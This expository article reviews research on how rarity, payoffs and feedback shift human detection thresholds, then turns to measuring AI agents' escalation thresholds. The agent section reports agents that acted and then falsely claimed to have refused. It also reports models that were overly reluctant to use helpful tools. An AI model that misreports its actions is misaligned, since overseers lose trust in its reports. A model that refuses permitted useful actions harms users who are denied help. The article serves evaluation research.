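*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 40–60% of images to a low-prevalence condition with targets in 1–30%, usually 2–5%.

The criterion was higher when targets were rare (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The sign is negative because Caruso and colleagues subtracted the low-prevalence criterion from the medium-prevalence one. The effect is very large by the standards of psychology, but g doesn't measure how far c moved, because its unit is the spread of criteria between people. Sensitivity showed no reliable change (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37).

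Caruso and colleagues then found two features of the experiments that were associated with larger shifts. The shift grew by about 0.05 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. It was also larger when people were told after every image whether their answer was right, known as trial-level feedback (b = −0.97, interval −1.86 to −0.08). Feedback summarising a whole block of images made no detectable difference, but all six estimates of its effect came from one publication. The shift did not differ reliably between novices and professionals, or between letters, baggage and medical images.

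The finding on feedback is weaker than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because Caruso and colleagues ran 24 such analyses. At the usual 5% level, about one would be expected to come out significant by chance. Experiments that give feedback may also differ from the rest in other ways. Experiments that switch feedback on and off for the same people provide better support.

Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, a sign of publication bias, since small studies with weak results may have gone unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation, but their test cannot distinguish between the two. They also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 effects that qualified. The true average may well be smaller than 1.80. A shift of zero is hard to believe, though, because even the range in which they expect the results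 of future studies to fall, −3.50 to −0.10, excludes zero.

### Deciding what counts and deciding when to stop

A person searching a suitcase has to judge whether each object looks enough like a weapon to report, and decide when to stop looking and call the suitcase safe. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed in 2010 that both thresholds change when targets are rare, so that searchers demand more evidence before they identify a target and stop looking sooner.

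There is good evidence that people stop searching early when targets are rare, since they declare images empty faster. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students look for a T among 24 similar shapes, with a T in 10% of the images. Students who took longer to answer "absent" were more accurate (a correlation of 0.79). In earlier eye-tracking work by the same researchers, searchers had never looked directly at the target in 76% of misses.

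Early stopping can look like a higher criterion because both lower the hit and false-alarm rates. A searcher who inspects everything, catches 84% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of empty images has a d' of 2 and a c of 0. If the same person starts inspecting only half of each image, they will catch about 45% of targets and raise false alarms on about 8% of empty images. Their c rises to about 0.75, although they judge each object as before. But their d' also falls, to about 1.3. Since Caruso and colleagues found little or no fall in sensitivity, early stopping on this scale can't be typical of the experiments they pooled.

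Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, tested the idea by removing the chance to stop. One group watched 24 shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key on seeing a target, with no separate images and no "absent" answer. Another group searched still images. The two groups together found 48% of targets when targets were moderately common and 44% when they were rare. The drop was about 6 points with moving shapes and 4 points with still images. If three-quarters of the effect came from stopping early, the drop should have been much smaller with moving shapes.

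In a second experiment, all participants looked for two targets, one present in 40% of displays and the other in 10%. Half the displays contained a target, so there was no reason to give up early, but participants missed the rarer target more often. Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity raises a threshold at an earlier stage. On their account, the visual system gives every object a rough score for how much it stands out and resembles the target, and the searcher inspects only objects that score high enough.

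These results show that people can miss rare targets without stopping early, but early stopping may still matter in ordinary search. The drops were small and imprecisely estimated, so there could still be a real difference between moving and still displays. Still images also stayed on screen for six seconds whatever the searcher did, which removed the usual reward for finishing quickly.

Two other explanations concern how people answer more than how they search. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* separates judgements about objects from guesses about whole images, where an unsure searcher answers "present" because most images so far have contained a target. Mitroff, who later reported the ultra-rare-item effect, proposed with a co-author in 2007 that searchers see the rare target but press the "absent" key out of habit. They reported that the effect of rarity vanished when people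 could correct their last answer, but Peltier and Becker note that later experiments failed to repeat this result.

### When rarity widens the category

In 2018 David Levari and colleagues reported an effect in the opposite direction. They showed participants coloured dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half fell from 50% to 6%, participants began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. Similarly, when clearly threatening faces or clearly unethical research proposals became rare, participants began to count milder cases as threatening or unethical. Levari and colleagues named this effect prevalence-induced concept change. In signal detection terms, participants lowered their criterion.

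Levari's participants received no feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that this was why Levari's results conflicted with the low-prevalence effect. They had people judge 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In each set, half of the first 200 dots were blue, and then only 10% were, though participants weren't told of the change. Among the 51 people whose data they analysed, the share of dots called blue fell after the change with feedback and rose without it. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case.

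Lyu and colleagues offer a simple explanation. People can track how often they say "blue" and, with feedback, their mistakes. Without feedback, someone who notices that they now rarely say "blue" may suspect that they have become too strict, and relax. With feedback, the same person sees many false alarms, and the obvious correction is to say "blue" less often. For example, an observer with a d' of 2 and a criterion of 0 makes about eight misses and eight false alarms per 100 dots when half are blue, but fewer than two misses and about 14 false alarms when 10% are blue.

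The order of the two sets also mattered. In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Those who began without feedback widened the category when it became rare, as before. Those who began with feedback did not widen it in the later set, and seemed to keep the strict criterion they had just learned.

So far the reversal has appeared mainly in classification, where people judge one item at a time. It has been clearest when the category has no sharp boundary, and it weakens when there is a right answer. In Wolfe's large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), people who received feedback showed the usual low-prevalence effect. Without feedback, the effect reversed, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Some studies of face matching without feedback have found a small reversal, and others have found no change.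 Fingerprint examiners who received no feedback showed neither the low-prevalence effect nor the reversal.

In search tasks, people who get no feedback mostly show a weaker low-prevalence effect or none, though Becker and colleagues gave no feedback and still found more misses for rare targets. The closest result to a reversal is in a conference abstract, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026). About 100 people searched for a T among Ls with feedback and about 100 others searched without it, at 80% and 20% prevalence. With feedback, lower prevalence brought more misses and shorter searches. Without it, misses and search times did not reliably change, but false alarms increased. This is at most a partial reversal, because if people had simply lowered their criterion, misses should also have fallen.

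People can also learn that targets are rare without feedback. The radiologists in the clinic got no immediate feedback on the cancers they missed, but they knew from experience that few patients have cancer. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes an experiment by Trueblood and colleagues in which telling people the prevalence before each block was enough to produce the low-prevalence effect. The direction in which the threshold shifts therefore seems to depend on whether people know that targets have become rarer.

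### How much of the shift is a mistake

Some of the shift is justified, because the best criterion also rises when targets are rare. Evans and colleagues call the effect "probably adaptive" in most natural situations. To judge how much of the shift is justified, the screener can be compared with an ideal observer, who has the same sensitivity but knows the prevalence and sets the criterion that minimises the total harm from errors.

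If the volunteers in the 2005 baggage experiment raised false alarms as often as they missed tools at 50% prevalence, their 7% miss rate implies a sensitivity (d') of about 2.95. At 1% prevalence, an observer with that sensitivity who wanted to make as few errors as possible would miss 53% of the tools. The volunteers missed 30%, so by this standard they reported tools too readily.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to sort images of white blood cells into normal cells and blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. The prevalence of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%. If sensitivity and the consequences of each decision stay the same, the ideal change in c is the change in the log odds of a target, divided by d'. The table applies this formula to their results and to the error rates from the mammogram study.

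| Observers | Change in prevalence | Actual change in c | Ideal change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, mammograms | 50% to 1% | +0.44 | about +2.9 |
| Novices, blood cells, with feedback | 50% to 20% | +0.59 | about +2.2 |
| Professionals, blood cells, with feedback | 50% to 20% | +0.26 | about +0.9 |
| Novices, blood cells, no feedback | 50% to 20% | −0.06 | about +1.8 |
| Professionals, blood cells, no feedback | 50% to 20% | −0.05 | about +0.9 |

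With feedback, people moved their criterion in the right direction, but less than a third as far as they should have. Part of the shortfall probably arises because the figures are averages over whole blocks, which include the time people took to notice the change. The calculation also assumes bell curves of equal width, but neither the delay nor this assumption seems likely to explain a gap this large.

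Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe found that professionals shifted less than novices. This may be because professionals were much better at recognising blast cells (a d' of about 1.6, against 0.6), since an observer with better evidence should adjust less for prevalence. Relative to the ideal, the two groups did about equally well, at 27% for novices and 30% for professionals. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest instead that experience steadied the professionals.

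If people try to balance their two kinds of error, as Lyu and colleagues propose, they will shift their criterion less than they should even with perfect feedback. For an observer with a d' of 2 at 10% prevalence, misses and false alarms are equally frequent at a criterion of about 0.7, but total errors are lowest at 1.1. Balancing therefore accounts for some of the shortfall, but not for shifts as small as those in the table.

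For the radiologists, the ideal change in the table rests on an assumption that is almost certainly false, namely that errors cost the same in the laboratory as in the clinic. Their laboratory criterion amounts to recalling a patient when the chance of cancer is above about 38%. In the clinic, the equivalent figure was about 1.2%. A threshold of 1.2% makes sense if a missed cancer is about 80 times as bad as a needless recall, and a threshold of 38% makes sense if it is less than three times as bad. The clinical threshold is much easier to defend. (Both percentages are rough, since the test used only 50 cancers, many of them subtle.)

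Wolfe suggests that low prevalence causes perhaps half of the misses in breast screening and that a "cure" would be valuable. By the study's figures, reading every mammogram as the radiologists did in the laboratory would catch 18 more of every 100 cancers and recall 7 more of every 100 healthy patients. At 1% prevalence, that is about 39 needless recalls for each extra cancer found, and at the usual 0.3% it is about 130. Either ratio could be acceptable, but the rise in misses alone is not enough to decide that.

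The clearest mistakes are in the rows without feedback, where the criterion should have risen but didn't. Mistakes are harder to identify with coloured dots, because there is no fixed boundary between purple and blue. A threshold can also stay too high after prevalence rises again. Novices who did the feedback part of the blood-cell task first finished it at 20% prevalence, then went straight to a block without feedback in which half of the cells were blasts. Their criterion averaged 0.89 in that block, although a criterion of 0 would have minimised errors, and it was no lower in the last 60 images than in the first 60. At the novices' average sensitivity, a criterion of 0.89 catches only about 30% of the blast cells.

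## How payoffs, planted targets and time change human thresholds

When targets become rare, people adjust their thresholds in the right direction but usually not far enough. They respond even less to payoffs, the gains and losses attached to each outcome. Psychologists compare the two because signal detection theory treats them alike. The stake on a target or non-target is what a right answer earns minus what a wrong one earns. The best criterion rises with the odds against a target and with the ratio of the non-target stake to the target stake. Tripling either the odds or the ratio raises it by ln 3 (about 1.1) divided by d'.

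David Green and John Swets reported in their 1966 textbook on signal detection theory that observers choose criteria that are less extreme than optimal. In 1981 Alice Healy and Michael Kubovy varied payoffs and prevalence in the same experiment. Participants saw numbers that stood for people's heights and judged whether each belonged to a man or a woman. Their criteria fell short of the optimum in both cases, but came closer when prevalence changed than when payoffs did.

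### One payoff experiment in detail

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, found the same difference among 319 people tested online. Two squares of dots appeared for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and participants chose the fuller one. On some trials a cue announced that one side was worth more. If it favoured the left, the payoffs were:

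| | Participant answers "left" | Participant answers "right" |
|---|---|---|
| **Left square is fuller** | 3 points | 0 |
| **Right square is fuller** | 0 | 1 point |

On other trials, every correct answer earned 1 point, but the cue indicated that one side was three times as likely as the other to be fuller. Participants never learned whether individual answers were correct. The table gives median criteria for cues that favoured the left. A higher criterion means more reluctance to answer "right".

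| Cue | Best criterion | Actual criterion | Actual as a share of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays three times as much, cue before the dots | 0.69 | 0.19 | 28% |
| Left pays three times as much, cue after the dots | 0.73 | 0.30 | 41% |
| Left is three times as likely, cue before the dots | 0.76 | 0.58 | 76% |
| Left is three times as likely, cue after the dots | 0.95 | 0.75 | 79% |

Cues that favoured the right gave similar shares, 31–34% for payoffs and 70–74% for prevalence. The prevalence cues indicated odds of 3:1, but the favoured side was fuller on only 66% of trials, or about 2:1. The fairer standard is 3:1, because participants had no feedback to show them that the cues were exaggerated. Measured against 2:1, they shifted somewhat too far.

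### Why people stop short

Stopping short costs very little. The best criteria above imply a typical d' of about 1.6. For an observer with that sensitivity, the 3:1 payoffs work out as follows:

| Criterion | Points per 100 trials | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignoring the payoffs) | 157 | 78% |
| 0.2 (about what participants did) | 162 | 78% |
| 0.7 (the best) | 166 | 73% |

Moving the criterion from 0.2 to 0.7 earns less than 3% more. According to the flat-maximum account, people adjust their criterion by noticing what earns more, and they stop when they can no longer notice a difference. The account predicts that they will do better where the reward curve is steeper. Observers do come closer to the best criterion when d' is about 2 than when it is 1, where the curve is flatter. But the account can't explain why prevalence moves people more than payoffs, because 3:1 odds and 3:1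 payoffs produce reward curves of exactly the same shape. Zheng and colleagues' participants also got no feedback, so they couldn't have noticed what earned more.

Todd Maddox and Corey Bohil propose that people want to be right as well as to earn. *Feedback effects on cost–benefit learning in perceptual categorization* describes how people's criterion usually settles between the one that earns the most and the one that is right most often. Under the payoffs above, the criterion that earns the most gives five more wrong answers per 100 than the most accurate one. When the two sides differ only in how likely they are, the same criterion achieves both goals, so people don't have to compromise.

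Ordinary feedback compares a person's earnings with those of someone who never makes a mistake. Bohil and Maddox (2003) argue in *On the generality of optimal versus objective classifier feedback effects* that this pushes people towards accuracy. Feedback can instead show what the best criterion would have earned on the same trial, so a participant who gives up a doubtful 1-point answer sees that the best strategy would have given it up too. Maddox and Bohil found that people put less weight on accuracy when they got this kind of feedback.

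Zheng and colleagues' participants also shifted their thresholds about a quarter less than they should have with the prevalence cues. Overconfidence could explain this shortfall, which the wish to be right does not. The best shift is inversely proportional to d', so a person whose d' is 1.6 but who believes it is 2.1 will shift only about three-quarters as far as they should.

People sometimes adjust too much for base rates rather than too little. Maddox and Bohil (1998), in *Overestimation of base-rate differences in complex perceptual categories*, used categories with complicated boundaries and found that most observers behaved as if the difference in base rates were larger than it was.

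### When the rare target pays more

In real screening, the rarest targets are often the most important, so payoffs and prevalence favour different targets. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, reproduced this conflict in a series of online experiments with about 36 people each. Participants searched for three possible targets under a time limit, in displays that contained at most one of them. When the rarer targets earned more points, participants found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same, but prevalence still had a stronger effect than payoffs.

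That ranking holds only for the rewards on offer, which were small. Participants' points earned them entries to a £25 lottery. In earlier work, Vidhya Navalpakkam and colleagues restored the detection of rare targets by raising the reward for finding them, but two other groups reported contradictory findings. Wolfe and colleagues found that people who collected items from a display and chose when to move on preferred the most valuable items, however rare. Time pressure may therefore partly explain why prevalence outweighed reward. Rewards also draw people's attention towards the rewarded target, so a fall in misses does not prove that the criterion moved.

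### Drift and noise

The criteria above are averages over many trials, but a person's criterion can move from one trial to the next. *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* tracked these shifts by having people rotate a line to mark their criterion before each stimulus appeared.

Michel Treisman and Thomas Williams proposed a theory of these movements in 1984. The criterion starts from a long-run setting, and each trial then shifts it in two ways. One shift makes the person more likely to repeat their last answer, because things in the world tend to persist. For example, a radar operator who has just seen a ship should be readier to see one a second later. The other shift moves the criterion towards the average of recent evidence, so that it keeps dividing the cases the person meets. Both effects fade over the following trials.

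When targets become rare, the pull towards recent evidence moves the criterion away from the level that minimises errors. For an observer with a d' of 2, the average evidence drops by 0.8 standard deviations as prevalence falls from 50% to 10%. That drop alone would lower the criterion, but the criterion that minimises errors rises by 1.1 standard deviations. Levari's participants, who received no feedback, also lowered their criterion when blue dots became rare.

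The criterion may also vary at random. If its standard deviation is s, the measured d' equals the true d' divided by √(1 + s²), and the measured criterion shrinks by the same factor. With s = 0.5, a true d' of 2 is measured as about 1.8. A person with an unsteady criterion therefore appears less sensitive than they are and seems to adjust their criterion less than they do.

Researchers disagree about how large this noise is. Aaron Benjamin, Michael Diaz and Serena Wee argued in 2009 that it is substantial in memory tests. They had people judge words singly and in groups, reasoning that a group averages out noise in the evidence but not in the criterion. David Kellen and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2012 and found very little criterion noise. Zheng and colleagues studied shifted criteria, which require a person to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to override the cue, rather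 than just which side it favours. Sensitivity fell in these conditions. In their model, the fall comes from noise in the shifted criterion, and the estimated noise was about equal for payoffs, prevalence and ratings of confidence.

### Change over a long watch

Thresholds also change over hours of work. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Later researchers used signal detection theory and found that false alarms often fall during a watch too, so much of the decline in detections comes from a rising criterion. Sensitivity also tends to fall when events come quickly and observers have to compare each one with something in memory.

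Some of the rise in threshold happens because people adjust to how common signals are. W. P. Colquhoun and Alan Baddeley showed in the 1960s that detection declines more steeply after practice sessions in which signals were common. People trained this way begin their watch expecting too many signals, then adjust. The decline may also be smaller in work that people care about. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites evidence that it may not occur when professionals read mammograms in a clinic.

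Searchers may also miss rare targets because their attention lapses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that searchers disengage more often when targets are rare. Lapses affect standard measurements much as early stopping does. The criterion seems to rise and d' seems to fall, even though observers judge the images they attend to exactly as before.

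If lapses last for several images, misses should cluster. *Error-prone states in visual search*, a conference abstract, reanalyzed several sets of search data and found that errors followed soon after other errors more often than chance predicts, especially when searchers got no feedback. Mind wandering could explain this, but so could a slowly drifting criterion, because misses are more likely while the criterion is high.

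### Learning a cutoff from rewards

Ido Erev's 1998 model replaces the ideal observer, who calculates the best criterion, with a learner who finds one by trial and error. It works as follows:

1. The learner has a row of possible cutoffs, spaced along the evidence scale. Each has a strength, and at the start the strengths favour no particular cutoff.
2. On each trial the learner picks a cutoff at random, with stronger cutoffs more likely, and reports a target if the evidence exceeds it.
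3. The learner compares the resulting payoff with a reference point, which reflects the payoffs they have come to expect.
4. A payoff above the reference point strengthens the chosen cutoff and, to a lesser degree, its neighbours. A payoff below it weakens them.
5. All strengths decay slightly, and the reference point moves towards the latest payoff.

On average, such a learner's cutoff starts near the middle and moves slowly towards the best one, so the learner looks conservative at any point along the way. The cutoff also keeps varying, because the learner never stops choosing at random. Erev reported that the model reproduced all 19 experimental regularities he considered, including some that other researchers had attributed to conservatism, probability matching or the gambler's fallacy.

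In the dot experiment, learning from earnings alone would be slow. Criteria of 0.2 and 0.7 differ in average earnings by 0.05 points per trial, while single-trial payoffs have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. A learner would need nearly 6,000 trials with each criterion before the difference reached twice its standard error.

Learning would take about a third as many trials with 3:1 prevalence as with 3:1 payoffs, because unequal payoffs mix 3-point and 1-point wins, which makes earnings more erratic. Even a learner with no interest in accuracy would therefore adjust more slowly to payoffs than to prevalence. This is an alternative to Maddox and Bohil's explanation for experiments with feedback, but it can't explain why Zheng and colleagues' participants, who received no feedback, also showed the difference.

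Models of this family differ in which outcomes move the criterion. Some older ones move it only after errors. In *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (2025), by contrast, rewards moved the criterion in both species tested, and missing rewards did not. If that also holds for human screeners, they have few chances to learn to report rare targets. At 1% prevalence, a screener who views 1,000 images can be rewarded for reporting a target only about ten times.

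### Bursts of frequent targets

Since prevalence moves people more than payoffs do, most remedies for missed targets raise the prevalence that screeners experience. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues had people search 1,000 baggage images without feedback, 2% of which contained a weapon. They inserted ten bursts of 40 images in which half contained a weapon and people learned after each answer whether it was right. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that people missed weapons no more often in the 2% images than in the bursts. False alarms rose as well and d' stayed about the same, so only the criterion had moved. The drawbacks were the added false alarms and 400 extra images to search for every 1,000 real ones.

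Feedback probably helped because it came during a burst, where it reveals many misses. In a stream with 2% targets, it reveals mostly false alarms, which probably explains why Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts in experiments with trial-level feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, therefore rejects ordinary feedback as a remedy. It adds that case-by-case feedback is impossible at a real checkpoint, because nobody would need the screener if someone already knew the right answer. Inserted cases avoid this problem, since whoever inserted them knows the answer.

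Later studies tried bursts on specialists who read cervical smears and on newly trained airport screeners. Both groups became more willing to report a target, and their sensitivity also rose. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts improve sensitivity only in tasks where the rarity of targets had reduced it. They also note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

### False feedback

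Another approach is to make people believe they are missing more targets than they are. Jeremy Schwark's team did this in a letter search by telling participants, on 20% of the displays without a target, that they had missed one. Participants then missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms. Because they also earned and lost points, the effect of the false feedback alone was unclear.

Kunar and colleagues tested feedback without points. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. Compared with a group that got no feedback, these participants missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms. Their criterion fell by about two between-person standard deviations, while d' did not reliably change. Flattering feedback, which put participants'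 miss rate at about 16%, had no detectable effect.

In a second experiment, researchers used false feedback that exaggerated both kinds of error, hoping to reduce both, but misses didn't fall and false alarms rose. False feedback also works only if people believe it, so it is a poor tool for professionals who will do the same job for years.

### Probe trials and planted weapons

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the extra targets through the work instead of grouping them. In their first experiment, students searched 250 displays for a letter T that appeared in 10% of them. Adding 50 probe displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback, raised the hit rate on the real displays about as much as a burst of 50 did. In a later experiment with 81 students and two possible targets, probes raised the overall hit rate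 from 69% to 74%. False alarms stayed below 2% throughout. The probes helped even without feedback, which suggests they work mainly by making targets seem more common.

Becker and colleagues conclude that sensitivity improved, because hits rose and false alarms did not. The false-alarm figures only weakly support this. If false alarms start at 1%, a change in criterion alone that raised hits from 69% to 74% would raise false alarms only to about 1.6%, which in the later experiment is less than one extra false alarm per student.

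Eye tracking provides better evidence. With probes, students looked earlier at shapes resembling the target that the probes usually contained, and the share of targets they never looked at fell from 18% to 12.5%, although they inspected no more shapes than before. This better guidance is a real gain in sensitivity, but only for the planted target. When all the probes contained one of the two targets, hits on the other did not improve. Wolfe and colleagues found something similar in 2007, when adding a water bottle to 44% of bags did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

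Many countries already require a version of this method at airports. Threat image projection inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and screeners who flag it learn immediately that it was planted. Screeners whose monthly scores fall too low must retrain. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. The performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how false alarms changed. Screeners can raise their scores on planted images by flagging more bags, so a rising score does not prove better sensitivity.

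### Catch trials against double reading

Extra cases take time that screeners could spend on other checks. Chen and Howe compared these two uses of time. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe's alternative had one person read each image and used the time saved for catch trials, extra images that always contained a target and came with feedback. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The participants, mostly students, knew about the catch trials and their purpose, as radiologists would need to.

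In the first experiment, readers looked for a faint letter T against a noisy background. A resampling test gave odds of about 9 to 1 that catch trials produced more hits than double reading, but only about 3 to 1 that they produced better sensitivity. The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and the odds of better sensitivity were slightly worse than even. Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, so it could have missed a modest gain or loss in sensitivity. The rise in false alarms in the second experiment is much more certain, with odds above 1,000 to 1.

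Chen and Howe advise against a clinical trial, and the arithmetic supports them. If catch trials had the same effect in a clinic where 0.3% of patients have cancer, about 13 more of every 100 healthy patients would be recalled needlessly, or roughly 43 extra recalls for every cancer present. Even if catch trials led to the detection of an additional 10% of all cancers, there would be more than 400 extra recalls for each additional cancer found.

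## Measuring an agent's threshold and its response to stated costs

An agent's threshold is easier to study than a radiologist's. A developer can give an agent the same case hundreds of times in fresh sessions, change one sentence about costs or prevalence, and measure how far the threshold moves. A radiologist can't reread a mammogram as if for the first time, and no hospital will change the consequences of a missed cancer for an experiment.

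### Building the test

The test needs risky and harmless cases that look alike. For the server agent, a developer could write one command that deletes a directory and pair it with two servers, one with a working backup and one whose backup failed last month. The word "delete" then appears equally often in risky and harmless cases, so the agent has to check the backup to tell them apart.

FLIPACT, a test for language models that Dong and colleagues published in October 2026, pairs each of two actions with each of two situations. For example, a humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, while an industrial dehumidifier does the reverse. A model therefore can't score well by reacting to the word "dangerously" or by always approving of humidifiers. A simple text classifier that Dong and colleagues trained on the questions did no better than chance on new situations and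 tools.

The developer then runs the agent and records both what it did and what it told the user, because these can differ. On the tasks where agents in *AgentAbstain* should have stopped, Liu and colleagues found that in 18% of runs the agent took no harmful action but also didn't refuse or ask a question. In another 2.6%, the agent acted and then claimed to have refused. Counting the silent halts as correct stops would raise Kimi K2.5's score on these tasks from 52% to 91%. It is best to report silent halts separately from hits and ordinary misses, because they do no damage but don't reach a person, as an escalation must.

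Each case needs several runs. Over three runs, GPT-5.5's result changed on 16% of the tasks where it should have stopped. Kimi K2.5's changed on 37%, even at temperature zero, which is supposed to make output repeatable. Overall pass rates for whole pairs were much steadier, varying by about three points.

If an agent flags 84% of 100 risky cases and 16% of 100 harmless ones, the 95% interval is about ±0.4 for d' and ±0.2 for c. When false alarms are rare, the developer needs more harmless cases to estimate z(F) as precisely, about 600 if the agent flags only 1% of them. Most researchers get their intervals by bootstrapping. They draw cases at random with replacement, recalculate d' and c, and repeat this thousands of times. Matched cases have to stay together in each draw because they share most of their content. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, kept together all texts that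 came from the same original.

Finally, the developer repeats the test with different stated costs and prevalences. Changing both at once is a useful check. If the stated prevalence falls from 10% to 1% while the cost of a miss rises from 10 escalations to 100, the two changes cancel exactly and the criterion should stay the same. The cases can stay half risky and half harmless, since an agent that sees each one in a fresh session can't notice the real proportion. The agent's d' should hardly change. If it does, the new wording has probably affected how the agent examines the cases as well as how much evidence it requires to escalate.

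### Precision and F1

Many evaluations report precision, the share of escalations that were warranted, or F1, which combines precision with the hit rate (as their harmonic mean). HiL-Bench, a benchmark for agents that should ask about missing information, uses a version called Ask-F1. Both measures change with the mix of test cases, even when the agent doesn't. Here is one agent with a d' of 2 and a criterion of 0:

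| Prevalence | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 84% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 84% | 16% | 37% | 0.51 |
| 1% | 84% | 16% | 5% | 0.10 |

This agent will seem excellent to a team testing it on a balanced set but useless on realistic traffic.

Tuning an agent to maximise F1 is worse than just reporting F1. At 1% prevalence, this agent's F1 peaks at about 0.32, with a criterion near 1.5, where it catches only 31% of risky commands. If a miss costs 100 times as much as an escalation, that criterion costs about 7,000e per 10,000 commands, compared with 3,240e for the criterion of 0, which looks poor in the table. F1 has no parameter for the cost of a miss. Precision is still useful for predicting how many false alarms a reviewer will face, provided prevalence is the same in the test as in deployment.

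### Caution or a preference for "No"

In FLIPACT, each question describes a situation and a tool and asks whether using the tool is wise. Dong and colleagues scored every action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it would bring the situation to normal, so the right answer is "Yes" whenever the score is above zero. They fitted a curve to each model's "Yes" answers. The curve's steepness measures sensitivity, and the criterion is the score at which the model would answer "Yes" half the time.

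The tests covered 44 open models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. The criterion could be estimated well for 21 models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, and 18 of these were reluctant to act. Larger models in a family were usually more sensitive, but size did not determine the criterion. For example, two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, both the same size, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

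The models also responded to whether an action would help but not to how much. None answered "Yes" reliably more often at a score of +3 than at +1. An agent with the same limitation would be hard to trust with a threshold that depends on the size of the damage. However, the questions gave only weak cues about the amount, through words like "slightly" and through what the model knew about the tool.

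A model that answers "No" too often when asked whether to use a tool may be cautious or may just be biased towards the word "No". To separate the two, Dong and colleagues also asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant going ahead. A cautious model is reluctant to act under both wordings, while a model biased towards "No" looks cautious under the first and reckless under the second. If a model's criterion is +3.5 under the first wording and −3.5 under the second, its real caution is the average, 0, and the 3.5 measures only its bias towards "No".

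Four of the 16 models tested this way, GLM-4-32B and three from the Qwen3.5 family, were much like that example. The other 12 were still reluctant to act once the preference had been removed. A developer who skipped this check might retrain a model when rewording the question would have been enough.

The order of the options can matter just as much. When Laubrock asked the base version of OLMo 2 whether short chat messages came from a human or an AI, the model called 89% of them AI with one order and none with the other. A test of an agent should therefore swap both the wording and the order, then average the results.

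FLIPACT doesn't measure escalation, because a model that rejects a tool can't hand the decision to anyone. The criteria measured on FLIPACT also transfer poorly to other benchmarks about when to act. Across models, they had almost no correlation with the criteria on three of four such benchmarks.

### Moving the criterion

Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. For each of five models, Dong and colleagues found a direction associated with the model's own "Yes" and "No" answers and steered the model along it. All five then called tools more often on When2Call, a benchmark about when a tool call is warranted. Mistral-24B changed the most, from calling a tool on 37% of examples to 55%.

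Steering has to be applied every time the model runs, so to make the change permanent, Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate their own steered answers, a form of distillation. The table shows results on FLIPACT questions held out from training. Sensitivity here is the slope of the fitted curve rather than d'.

| Model | Criterion | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 → −2.11 | 0.47 → 0.55 | 60% → 64% |
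| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 → +0.86 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 65% → 70% |
| gemma-3-12b | +2.17 → +0.30 | 0.36 → 0.35 | 59% → 61% |
| Mistral-24B | above +3 → +0.19 | 0.59 → 0.42 | 59% → 62% |

None of the changes in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the estimates for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-24B were too imprecise to rule out a real change. On outside benchmarks, the criterion moved towards acting in all 23 scored combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy rose where a model had started out too reluctant to act, and mostly fell or stayed level where it had started out too ready to act. This is the pattern expected if only the criterion changed.

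On Yes/No questions, most of the shift was a stronger preference for "Yes". Something else must have changed too, because the criterion also moved on two benchmarks that have no "Yes" answer. Dong and colleagues checked two models on those benchmarks, and in both the criterion moved further than in copies trained only to favour "Yes".

By contrast, training on correct answers raised accuracy on FLIPACT by 17 to 24 points and changed both sensitivity and criterion, but the gain in sensitivity didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

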